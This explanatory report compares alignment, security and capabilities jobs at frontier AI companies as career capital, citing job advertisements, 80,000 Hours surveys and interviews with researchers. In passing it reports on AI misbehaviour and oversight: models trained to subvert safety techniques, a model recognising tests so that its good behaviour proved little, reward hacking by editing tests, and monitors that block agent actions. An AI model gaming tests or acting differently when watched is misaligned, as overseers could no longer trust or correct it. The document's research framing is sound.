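# Safety Roles and Capabilities Roles at Frontier AI Companies as Sources of Career Capital

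## The roles compared and the meaning of career capital

An engineer has two job offers from the same frontier AI company. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the limit of current capability. One job is on a pretraining team, where she would help make the company's next model more capable. The other is on an alignment team, where she would study whether models do what people intend and how to correct them when they don't. She worries about the harm advanced AI could do, and in ten years she wants to be working to prevent it.

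Some people in her position take the pretraining job because they expect it to make their later safety work more valuable. Others think the alignment job gives most of the same benefit with fewer downsides. To compare the offers, she needs to know what people on each team do and what she hopes to have gained when she leaves.

The pretraining job is a capabilities role, meaning a technical job whose main aim is to make models more capable. The alignment job is a safety role, whose main aim is to reduce harm from models. Security roles protect code, systems and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, sabotage or unauthorised use. They count as safety roles in this comparison, but the work differs enough to need separate treatment.

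### How a frontier model is made

The models are mostly large language models, neural networks that read text as small units called tokens and write it one token at a time. Work on a model starts with data. According to OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)*, an advertisement for research engineers and scientists, a dedicated team filters the raw data, removes duplicates, checks quality and splits the result into tokens.

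In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. A large run repeats this across thousands of chips, often for months, and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI's Training team produces models for the rest of the company. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* lists architecture, datasets and optimisation as the team's research subjects.

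Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task inside an environment, such as a code repository with a bug. A grader, usually another program or model, scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Agent Post Training Context Research* describes the team that builds these environments and graders as the place "where new model capabilities get made". Anthropic's Horizons team leads the company's reinforcement learning and has contributed to every release of its model, Claude.

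The next stage is evaluation. Some tests measure how well the model codes or reasons. Safety teams handle the tests that measure whether it could help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. The last stage is deployment, when the company runs the finished model for its customers (engineers call this inference) and adds safeguards to catch misuse.

The order is looser in practice. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team, for example, develops tests to show when unsafe behaviour emerges during training, well before there is a finished model to evaluate. Infrastructure and security teams work at every stage.

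### What the teams do in a week

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the work in their job advertisements. Recruiters write these to attract applicants, so the advertisements are better evidence of which tasks exist than of how much time each task takes or how much of the interesting work a new hire gets.

Pretraining teams spend quiet weeks running experiments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* gives as sample projects comparing the compute efficiency of different versions of the Transformer (the network design behind these models), preparing large datasets and scaling training jobs to thousands of chips. For launch weeks, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* warns of on-call duty, long days and problems on evenings and weekends. The fault might lie in a chip, the network between chips, or the training dynamics, meaning how the model's errors change during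 the run. The ideal candidate for that job wants to do about half research and half engineering.

Infrastructure work is closer to conventional software engineering, but at an unusual scale. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Data Infrastructure*, the company's Workload team designs and runs the systems for training and inference so that researchers don't have to think about how a job is spread across a huge number of chips. Another team, Training Runtime, keeps the largest runs supplied with data and moves the model's saved state safely between machines. OpenAI's *Technical Lead Manager* lists GPT-5.5 among the models that team worked on and defines success as runs that stay fast, reproducible and easy to debug.

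A reinforcement learning engineer spends much of the week building tasks for a model to practise on. In Anthropic's Horizons team, one group does this for cybersecurity. Its engineers design environments, run experiments and evaluations, and deliver the result into a production model's training run. OpenAI's equivalent team covers coding, computer use, coordination between agents and long tasks.

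On the alignment side, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists representative projects. In one, the engineer trains a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measures how well it succeeds. Another uses reinforcement learning with several models to test debate, a proposal to have models argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. More routine projects include writing scripts that generate test questions and building tools to measure the effectiveness of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. People on the team also write papers and give talks, and some of their experiments feed into the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models have become.

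OpenAI has a comparable opening, *Researcher, Recursive Self Improvement Safety*. Recursive self-improvement is the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The role's tasks include tracking how close models are to automating the company's technical staff, prototyping ways to verify that companies or countries comply with a future safety agreement, and training "model organisms", which are models deliberately taught to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. On safety teams generally, some people develop methods and others get those methods working in released models.

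Interpretability researchers try to work out what is going on inside a trained model. At Anthropic they reverse-engineer the algorithms in a model's weights, looking for features (internal patterns that correspond to something recognisable) and the circuits that connect them. They test ideas quickly on toy models and then at scale on large ones. The engineers who support them work on infrastructure. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes pipelines that collect and shuffle petabytes of a model's internal activity, and a custom inference system that lets a researcher alter that activity while the model produces an answer. The team now contributes to safety audits of frontier models, which have deadlines.

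Dangerous-capability evaluation starts with the question of how a model could cause a catastrophe and what abilities it would need. According to Heaton's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, the team then designs tests for those abilities, runs them on current models at large scale, predicts when the missing abilities might appear, and builds safe demonstrations to show to experts. The team sits in Anthropic's policy organisation. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* role, engineers stage simulated attacks and defences between AI agents and turn the findings into demonstrations for policymakers.

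OpenAI gives this work to its Preparedness team. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a specialist who writes accounts of how a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system might unfold, and checks with colleagues that the tests cover them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* describes another specialist, who designs the tests and keeps old ones up to date.

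80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists information security among the roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, with protecting model weights as its example. Weights are stored as files, so a thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The daily work of preventing this is deciding which employees and programs can access the weights, reviewing code changes, searching logs for signs of an intruder, and rehearsing the response to a break-in.

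### What career capital is

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers. It uses "career capital" to mean anything a person accumulates that leaves them better placed to make a difference, or to find fulfilling work, later on. There are five components in 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*:

- Skills and knowledge, which the organisation considers the most important, and which grow fastest in a job that stretches a person and gives them plenty of feedback.
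- Connections, including future collaborators, mentors, supportive friends and people with influence.
- Credentials, in a broad sense that covers a degree, a reference, a body of work or a reputation, so long as it convinces a future employer.
- Character, meaning traits such as integrity, humility and sound judgement, which colleagues and incentives can strengthen or wear down.
- Runway, the length of time a person could live comfortably with no income.

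The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, leaves out character in its reference entry on career capital and lists only the other four components.

*Should young EAs really focus on career capital*, a critical essay on the same forum, points out that career capital is made up of different kinds of thing, namely human, social, cultural and economic capital. There is no natural way to weigh a good mentor against a year's savings. An engineer can compare them only by asking what each would add to a particular later goal, in this case safety work ten years from now. A skill that would double her salary at a bank might add very little to that work.

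The value of career capital also depends on how long a person has to use it. An 80,000 Hours article gives a rough calculation for someone with only five years to do useful work. If she spends the first year on training that makes her 30% more productive for the remaining four, she produces 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work, compared with 5 if she had started at once. So a detour can be worthwhile even over a short period, though the net gain in this example is small. For people who expect AI to transform the world within five years, a detour therefore needs to offer a larger gain. But the article also advises them to be in the best possible position when the most consequential decisions arrive, and not to be certain that those decisions will arrive soon.

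Some of a job's benefits are not career capital, because the employee loses them when she leaves. 80,000 Hours mentions stronger models, more compute, better experimental infrastructure and more information as advantages of working inside a frontier company. Nearly all of this is access that ends with the job. She may keep some of what she gained by using it. A paper she wrote using an unreleased model stays on her CV, and she keeps her sense of how such models behave, which remains useful at least until newer ones behave differently. She also keeps her skills, friendships and savings. The savings could be considerable from either a safety or a capabilities role, since Anthropic has advertised base salaries starting at $315,000 for alignment work in San Francisco and £250,000 for pretraining in London.

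Some knowledge is only partly transferable. Anthropic tells applicants for its pretraining job that their institutional knowledge will compound in ways that "can't be easily transferred". That may appeal to someone who plans to stay, but for someone who plans to leave, it means that part of what she learns will apply only to Anthropic's code and machines. She may also know things that she has promised not to repeat.

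A job can also leave someone with liabilities. Unsold shares in a former employer create a conflict of interest, which governments and independent evaluators may care about when they hire. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

### Why frontier experience is thought scarce

Very few companies train frontier models. 80,000 Hours counted four leaders (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic) and two contenders (Mistral and xAI) in the summer of 2024. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, from its newer career guide, includes the Chinese company DeepSeek among the frontier labs. Even if the list is generous, the people who have helped train a frontier model are a small fraction of those who work in machine learning.

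Reading is a poor substitute for working at a frontier AI company, because much of what people learn there is unpublished. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware and the details of the training data. Outsiders also can't easily rediscover it all by experiment, because some failures appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks, and few people outside these companies have that many.

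It is harder to say how much this scarcity is worth to a career. 80,000 Hours rates frontier companies among the best places to gain AI-specific career capital, but its review draws on three surveys of people it considers knowledgeable, which provide informed opinion rather than data on career outcomes. It also thinks that government institutes, nonprofits and academic groups often offer good career capital. The scarce things also do not all come from the same source. Both of the engineer's offers would put the company's name on her CV, but she would have to work on a large pretraining run to gain hands-on experience of one.

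### Roles that are hard to classify

Job titles and mission statements do not reliably show whether a role is a safety role or a capabilities role. Anthropic describes its pretraining job as contributing to "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems". In its advertisement for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, which is plainly a safety job, OpenAI asks for engineers who can "push the boundaries of our frontier models".

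This report classifies each role by its main aim. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the team would have done its job if it had made the model safer but no more capable. Side effects don't change the classification, so alignment research is still safety work even when it also makes a model more useful.

Post-training roles are the hardest to classify, because the same methods serve both safety and capabilities. OpenAI's Agent Post-Training team counts as a capabilities team, although factuality is one of its subjects. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* role also involves building training environments and data, but it counts as a safety role because its purpose is to turn real failures into training that prevents similar incidents. Anthropic's cybersecurity group is less clear-cut. It aims to help defenders by making models better at writing secure code and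 repairing vulnerabilities. A model that improved at neither would be a failure for the group, so its roles count as capabilities roles.

Work on a model's character counts as safety work when its aim is like that of Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* role, which is to train models for better moral reasoning and honesty. The stated goal of OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role is "safer, more capable base models", which covers both safety and capabilities. The role counts as a safety role because its tasks are to detect unsafe behaviour early and to change pretraining so that the model starts out safer.

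Monitoring and reliability work can be part of either a safety role or a capabilities role. An engineer who watches deployed agents for harmful actions has a safety role, and one who watches a training run for crashed machines has a capabilities role, even if both use the same dashboard software. Keeping a pretraining cluster running is capabilities work, while keeping safety audit tools running is safety work.

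## The argument that safety roles give most of the benefit at lower cost

For the engineer with two offers, the case for taking the alignment job has five premises:

1. The two jobs teach largely the same skills, or at least the ones that later safety work requires.
2. Both jobs give similar access to unreleased models, compute, code and internal information, because they are at the same company.
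3. The alignment job would earn her as much credibility as the pretraining job, or more, with the people she will later need to convince.
4. The alignment job does less harm than the pretraining job, and some direct good.
5. She can get the alignment job.

If all five are true, she should take it. She would give up only a little career capital and would spend the intervening years reducing the risk she worries about instead of adding to it.

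"Most of the benefit" is a claim about the retained share, which is the fraction of the pretraining job's career capital, valued for later safety work, that the alignment job would also give her. Call that share r, and call the whole of the pretraining job's career capital C. By choosing alignment she loses (1 − r)C. Against this she can set E, any career capital that only the alignment job would give her, and D, the amount by which its direct effects on the world are better. The alignment job is the better choice when

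D + E > (1 − r)C

Nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit, but invented numbers can illustrate how they interact. If C is 10, r is 0.8 and E is zero, she loses 2 by taking the alignment job, so its direct effects need to be better than the pretraining job's by more than 2. If r is 0.4, she loses 6. The alignment job could still be the better choice when r is 0.4 if pretraining work does enough harm, and it could be the worse choice when r is 0.8 if the two jobs do about the same amount of harm.

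### What follows if one premise is false

If the skills turn out not to overlap much, the engineer would still leave the alignment job with a well-known employer on her CV, but r would fall, perhaps a long way, because skills are such a large part of career capital. How much she loses depends on her plans. She may need experience with large training runs if she later wants to check whether companies are obeying a limit on them, but she may not need it to design tests for deception.

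If safety staff have much less access than their pretraining colleagues, her career capital loses only what she could have learned from the extra access. The lack of good models and compute would do more damage to her alignment research, so D would shrink as well.

A gap in credibility would matter only to some audiences. Pretraining engineers might dismiss a safety researcher because she has never trained a large model, while a government department hiring evaluators might not care.

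The argument is weakest in its claim about harm. If the two jobs have equally good or bad direct effects, D is zero and she only has to compare their career capital. Anyone who claims that the alignment job gives *most* of the benefit accepts that the pretraining job may give more. So unless the alignment job offers something else to make up the difference, she should take the pretraining job, even if r is 0.9.

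If she can't get the alignment job, the comparison doesn't help her, even if it is correct. She is then choosing between the pretraining job and whatever else is open, such as a safety job at a nonprofit, an ordinary engineering job, or applying again next year. The other four premises give no reason to prefer the pretraining job to these alternatives.

### The 80,000 Hours survey

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* is an early record of the debate. The organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. It chose people it thought were well informed and knew disagreed with each other, and it anonymously published the 11 answers it received. The answers informed its review of frontier companies, first published in June 2023, and one refers to GPT-4 as if OpenAI had not yet released it.

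80,000 Hours thinks the 11 answers probably represent the wider range of views fairly. But it chose whom to ask, and half of those people didn't reply, so the survey is better evidence of which positions informed people held than of how many held each. The survey also didn't ask them to compare a capabilities role with a safety role at the same company.

Expert 1 made that comparison anyway. Expert 1 wanted labs to slow down, yet thought that a junior person who could get a technical job at one should probably take it if it suited them better than the alternatives, because the skills they gained would probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities did harm. But Expert 1 said applicants should first ask about the safety teams, rather than assume that they must choose between a pure capabilities role and nothing. Expert 1 also expected that people could often tilt their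 jobs towards safety projects, and that this would usually teach them more that was useful for later safety work. The advice would probably change if a month's progress in capabilities did much more harm than a month's progress in alignment did good.

Three respondents were firmly against capabilities work. Expert 3 argued that humanity is likely to destroy itself if it builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) well before it knows how to direct it, and that the harm of hastening this outcome outweighs any insight or influence gained. Expert 3 made an exception for strictly private research by a team able to recognise an unsafe system and hold it back. Expert 5 advised working only for companies that neither push the frontier nor publish their advances. Expert 9 argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities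 both speeds up alignment and leaves more time for it. Expert 9 also said that the team matters as well as the company, since some organisations with a poor reputation have good alignment teams, while some that talk constantly about safety have large teams doing the opposite.

Other experts' answers depended on the particular work. Expert 2 defended research that is partly capabilities work but is needed for safety, such as methods for using AI to help people supervise more capable AI. Expert 6 did not find the label "capabilities" very useful and asked instead whether a project removes a bottleneck to AGI, for example by making the training of large models more efficient. Expert 6 thought people should avoid such projects, even to advance their careers, unless the work has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. That would rule out many pretraining jobs, though Expert 6 told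 students not to worry about their projects. Expert 7 was sceptical by default but would accept some capabilities work if it brought a large enough benefit elsewhere.

Expert 11 thought capabilities work at a major lab is probably worthwhile for someone who improves trust between the labs, and between the labs and the public. As a benchmark, Expert 11 suggested a 1% reduction in one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it after building transformative AI first. A contribution a tenth of that size might be too small to justify the job.

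### 80,000 Hours and Zvi Mowshowitz

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* is the closest thing to a direct defence of the premises about career capital. Its writer had already accepted a job on a frontier company's safety team. The essay lists experienced mentors, unreleased models, large amounts of compute and a prestigious employer among the attractions of such a job, and rates it among the best ways to learn practical AI research and engineering. The writer deliberately did not compare the job with any particular alternative, so the essay supports the claim that a safety role gives a lot of career capital but does not show how much more a capabilities role would give.

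80,000 Hours sums up its position on frontier companies as "it's complicated", but it distinguishes sharply between safety and capabilities roles. It thinks safety and security roles can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. They are less likely than most jobs there to speed up AI, and when they do, it thinks the reduction in risk often outweighs the harm. It advises people to avoid research and engineering jobs that make models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to be enthusiastic about its success.

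The organisation also considers whether someone may take a slightly harmful job to do more good later. It does not rule this out, but it is wary because people can use that reasoning to excuse unethical conduct, and it recommends trying hard to build the same career capital elsewhere. It also warns anyone following Expert 1's advice that it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles instead.

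Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects more strongly to capabilities roles. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an April 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "very reasonable" to take a safety job at a lab if the applicant has checked that the work is real safety work and won't in effect become capabilities work. But he thought it indefensible for someone who shares his view of the danger to help build frontier models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind for career capital or influence. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly pushing the frontier in dangerous ways, and he thought anyone who needs experience with AI could get it elsewhere. He was more open to jobs at Anthropic for people who investigate the company themselves and would leave at once if it asked them to do something harmful.

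Mowshowitz also doubts the idea of career capital itself. He thinks people who understand AI and can build things will reach the right positions without having worked for a famous employer. If he is right, the credential from either job is worth less than the engineer supposes, and the comparison depends more on what each job would teach her.

He describes himself as a moderate. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* opposes even safety jobs at these companies, while his interviewer, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, mentioned people with generally sound judgement who think it's insane not to take almost any role at a lab.

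### The case for capabilities roles

Expert 8 in 80,000 Hours' survey gave the fullest defence of capabilities roles, starting with the point that the two fields are hard to tell apart. Work on interpretability, or on making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, could advance both. A pure gain in safety can even be dangerous if it hides evidence of a deeper problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

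The boundary between safety and capabilities work also changes over time. Expert 8 noted that many people now see interpretability and the alignment of existing models as valuable long-term bets, although both were on the edge of the field several years earlier. Subjects that look like capabilities work today, such as continuous learning, may turn out to be just as important. If so, people worried about AI risk should work in many areas of machine learning, so that some of them already have the right expertise when it becomes relevant to safety. An engineer who joins the alignment team because of its label may develop skills for an outdated version of the problem.

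Expert 8 believed that much of the good safety researchers do comes from influencing colleagues and the field's norms rather than from their research. The people who build the models will have to accept and apply safety ideas, so it helps if some of them already understand the risks. On this view, the tenth risk-aware person on an alignment team may add less than the first on a pretraining team. Expert 8 also thought one more researcher would hardly speed up a field that already attracts billions of dollars.

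These points imply a smaller D, because they lower the estimates of both the harm of a capabilities role and the special value of a safety role. They also imply a smaller r, because the pretraining job gives standing and expertise in a part of the field where few people think about risk.

Expert 4 was more hesitant and saw considerations of similar size on both sides. More people with relevant skills would mean better safety work later, and more risk-aware staff could build support for safety inside companies, but faster progress would leave less time for alignment and governance. On balance, Expert 4 favoured capabilities roles as training, provided people keep friends who worry about AI risk and keep reading about it, but favoured them as a way to influence a company only for very senior people. Expert 10 thought the effective altruism community worried too much about the marginal engineer,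 whose effect on capabilities is usually small and easily outweighed by better safety research at the company and the engineer's own career capital.

Some people on online AI safety forums also argue that newcomers can learn faster in capabilities roles. Safety doesn't have enough mentors or funding for all its applicants, so many newcomers can't get good training in it. Capabilities work gives faster feedback, because an engineer can see whether a change improved the model, and the skills transfer to safety work. If the most important safety work is more than five years away, they argue, learning quickly should come first. Critics reply that alignment work often lacks such clear feedback, and that people learn to manage without it only by trying.

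Proponents of this argument accept that a safety job in industry is better than a typical AI job for those who can get one, and they prefer work on applications to work on building AGI. They mainly dispute the assumption that a safety role is available. The engineer already has an offer for the alignment job, so most of their argument doesn't apply to her.

### What has changed since 2023

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at leading AI companies. In 2023, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles at the leading labs were likely to be among the most impactful in the world, and one of its sections was headed "It's often excellent career capital". The current version says "some" instead of "many", and the heading is now "It could be very good career capital", followed by a mention of possible downsides. 80,000 Hours decided on the revision in May 2024 because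 events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies. These included the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and the departure of several senior safety staff. 80,000 Hours still recommends considering the safety roles.

Since the survey was anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether its respondents have moved too. More recently, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work, because safety work aims to produce models that do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He therefore asks whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general.

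Nanda agrees with Expert 8 that the fields overlap, but he still thinks people should choose work centred on safety, because companies won't necessarily do that work for commercial reasons alone. When a problem becomes urgent, companies tend to use the proven fix, usually more training examples. He expects that fix to fail against a model that deceives people, so someone needs to have developed alternatives beforehand.

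Ben Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed the choice in *Your Biggest Lever* (The Cognitive Revolution, May 2026). He gives career capital somewhat less weight than he used to, because the years in which people can have the most impact now seem closer, though he still advises planning over five or ten years. He rates frontier companies among the best places for alignment research, partly because researchers there can get their methods into the product. He would also be alarmed if none of them employed anyone worried about safety.

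But Todd warned that people find it very convenient to conclude that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well. He traced much of the disagreement over lab jobs to different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment research has little hope want an indefinite pause and see lab jobs as an obstacle to it. Those who think humanity will probably come through want to improve the odds by working inside the labs.

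Wiblin reported in June 2026 that, according to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Shah's team is now held back less by finding ideal methods than by getting obviously useful ones adopted in a complicated organisation. The team needs implementers as well as researchers. An implementation role on a safety team may therefore teach more of what a capabilities engineer learns, but this shift could also make a capabilities background more valuable to a safety team.

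### Evidence that would bear on each premise

People who have done both kinds of job can say what they learned from each. Hiring patterns are also evidence. If safety teams prefer applicants who have worked on large training runs, those applicants probably learned something there that safety teams value and can't easily teach. If engineers move freely between safety and capabilities roles, the skills probably overlap.

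The best evidence on access would be company rules on who may see which models, code and results, and records comparing the compute safety teams receive with what the company promised them. General statements about openness are much weaker evidence.

Evidence on credibility has to come from each audience separately. We can learn something about whom each audience finds credible from whom governments hire, whom legislatures call to testify, and whose ideas capabilities researchers adopt. But well-known witnesses differ in seniority and fame as well as in the teams they came from, so an experiment that showed people the same warning and varied only the speaker's former job would be more convincing.

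People's later careers are evidence of both the skills and the credibility they gained from a role, but this evidence is easy to misread. People who join alignment teams usually want to do safety work already. If they are more likely than people who took capabilities roles to be doing safety work ten years later, the job may have prepared them well, or they may have cared more from the start.

To judge harm, the engineer would want estimates of how much sooner the next model arrives when one more person joins a pretraining team, and of how much alignment research has also sped up new models. An obvious test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. 80,000 Hours notes that it is widely considered an alignment technique and has arguably sped up the whole field.

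The premise that people can get safety roles is, in principle, the easiest to test, using figures for applications, offers and transfers between teams. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that many more people want to join safety teams than the companies can hire, but gives no numbers.

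## Skills learned on safety, security and capabilities teams

After three years on the alignment team, the engineer would probably be good at testing for behaviour that a model might hide, whereas the same time on the pretraining team would teach her how a large training run normally behaves and what to do when it goes wrong. Either job would make her a better programmer and a more careful experimenter. What she gives up by choosing alignment depends on which skills her later safety work will need and how many of them AI will have taken over by then.

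### Experiments and research taste

Safety and capabilities teams both run experiments constantly. A pretraining researcher comparing two versions of the Transformer knows in advance that the better one is whichever makes fewer errors with the same amount of computing. An alignment researcher testing whether a model deceives people must first decide what counts as deception, then rule out innocent explanations for the model's behavior.

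*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how easily safety testing can go wrong. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none. But the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was aligned. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about a test with its activity on prompts about a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity. After that, the model no longer seemed to recognise the tests, and the researchers could go back to measuring its behaviour. People who work through a problem like this learn to distrust a perfect score, which is useful in almost any later safety job.

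Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a different mistake in the first half of 2024. It was working on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features that people can recognise. The team measured its progress by how accurately the technique reconstructed that activity, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much from improving this measure. He learned more once the team tried to use the technique. It was good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than much simpler methods when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. Researchers on the team can now follow their curiosity for about two weeks before they have to look for an objective task that shows whether they have learned anything useful.

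Alignment and interpretability teams give more practice at judging weak evidence than capabilities teams do. Safety researchers often want methods for AI systems that don't exist yet, so they can't check whether the methods work on those systems. Pretraining researchers can fool themselves too, for instance when a change that helped a small model does nothing for a large one, but they soon find out because the company goes on to train the large model.

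Research taste is the ability to make good high-level research decisions, such as which problem to study and which experiment would settle it. People learn it slowly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether her code works, but may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment was well designed and months to learn whether the project was a good idea. He advises newcomers to work first on the skills they can learn faster and rely on a mentor's taste in the meantime.

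That somewhat supports the argument that people learn faster on capabilities teams, where results are easier to score. But taste is partly specific to a subject. Someone who can predict which change to the Transformer will still help at a hundred times the scale may not know which odd behaviour in today's models deserves six months of study.

The manager may matter as much as the research area. Nanda warned that some industry teams give researchers a lot of freedom while others want them to work as engineers on somebody else's agenda, and he suggested asking a team's current members about this privately. If the engineer would spend her time on the alignment team writing scripts for other people's projects, she might develop more research taste under a good mentor in pretraining.

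### Training runs, reinforcement learning and debugging

Capabilities teams have their clearest advantage in training large models. Alignment researchers train models too, but they usually adjust the behaviour of a model that somebody else has pretrained, which takes far less computing power. They rarely work on the largest training runs.

The engineer might need this experience to check whether companies obey a limit on training, or to change the pretraining data so that a model starts out safer. To study a finished model, she could manage with a general understanding of pretraining, which she could learn from colleagues.

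She also wouldn't learn all of pretraining by joining the pretraining team. According to Nanda, machine learning engineering has become a little less important to employers because fewer people now train their own models. Companies do massive runs instead, and each person works on a piece. After two years, a new hire who works on the system that feeds data to the chips might know that system very well but know little about how her colleagues chose the data.

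The two kinds of team overlap much more in reinforcement learning. Capabilities teams build most of the environments and graders, but a grader that rewards the wrong thing is a problem for both. For example, if a coding environment gives full marks whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to edit the tests. Engineers call this reward hacking. Reward hacking makes a product less useful and could be dangerous in a more capable model.

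Safety staff get a good deal of practice with reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI's agent safety training team builds its own, and Nanda's team has been reading transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning to look for strange behaviour. An alignment job could teach an engineer most of what she needs to design environments, but less about the infrastructure that runs thousands of them at once.

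Ordinary programs usually stop with an error message when something breaks, but a model with a mistake in its training code may just perform badly. Anyone who trains models learns to look for such mistakes, whatever the team. Few people outside the pretraining and infrastructure teams have to deal with chip and network faults on a large scale, though interpretability engineers deal with some because they run large systems of their own.

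### Evaluations, threat models and security

Safety teams are the better place to learn evaluation design. Capabilities teams also write tests, but a coding test only has to show whether a model can do a task. A safety test may have to show how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, or how much help a determined criminal could get from it. The designer has to consider how a reassuring result could be wrong.

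Threat modelling, which comes before the tests, means working out how a particular harm could come about. It is a large part of the job on OpenAI's Preparedness team and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, but a pretraining engineer has little reason to do it. The skill transfers well because governments and independent evaluators have to answer the same questions.

Security engineers also do threat modelling, usually of intruders who want to steal the company's model weights. Because they work in the company's production systems, they gain more of a capabilities engineer's software skills than many alignment researchers do, but they learn much less about running experiments on models.

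Some of their work now concerns AI agents as well as people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to the company, a monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious.

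Containing unreliable AI systems requires deciding what an agent may do without permission and which cases people should review. Security engineers already make similar decisions about employees and software, so their skills should transfer well. Without experience of alignment research, though, they may find it harder to explain why an agent misbehaved or to train the next one not to.

### The gap between research and implementation

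Production software engineering is the skill safety researchers are most likely to lack. Nanda described it as the ability to work in a large codebase that hundreds of people have written and nobody can keep in their head at once. The engineer has to know when to investigate how a component works and when to trust it. Nanda thinks this is much harder to learn outside a technology company, although an exceptional researcher can get by without it.

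The best evidence that safety teams need more of it comes from a report by MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman, who wrote the report, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees worked for frontier companies, nonprofits, think tanks, safety businesses, funders and government bodies.

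Teichman found that frontier companies have distinct roles for researchers, who develop safety methods, and implementers, who get them into the product. An implementer has to make sure changes that reduce harmful answers don't make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

According to the report, nobody can study this work outside the companies, and it requires software engineering skills that people usually learn over years in industry. The companies fill most implementation posts with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Outsiders have a better chance of a research post, particularly if they know how to evaluate language models.

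MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so we can't tell from it how many employers share a view. MATS also chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it has an interest in the results, since it trains people for safety jobs and asks for donations to do so. The finding about implementation is more credible because it goes against that interest, implying that a fellowship like MATS's own can't fully prepare people for some of the jobs. The interviews focused on technical safety, with some on governance, so we can learn little from them about security teams.

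Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a similar account in an interview Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025. He explained why even an obvious improvement can be hard to make. Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini and run it on a single system. The model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly affect any of the others.

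Shah said this was why, over the previous year or two, his team had come to need implementers more than people who want to write a paper about the best possible method. The team now gives software engineering more weight relative to machine learning research than it used to. He still values research taste and conceptual ability, because an implementer has to design good evaluations and avoid tuning the system to pass them.

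These two accounts are the strongest evidence that safety research alone leaves a gap in a person's skills. They may not be fully independent, because MATS was interviewing unnamed research leads during the same months, and Shah could have been one of them. But Shah gives a plausible reason for the shortage MATS reports, and that reason would apply to any company that sells one model to millions of people.

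Neither account shows that the engineer should join a capabilities team to fill the gap. The existing engineers whom MATS mentions could have come from product, data or security teams as easily as from pretraining. If she takes the alignment job, she will be an existing employee too and can start learning the company's systems. MATS doesn't establish how often companies let safety researchers move into implementation.

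She therefore can't compare the two offers on this skill until she knows which kind of alignment job she has been offered. In an implementation role, she would learn much of the production engineering that she could learn in the pretraining job. In a research role on small models, with code that no other team uses, she might learn very little of it.

### What decides whether a company uses a safety method

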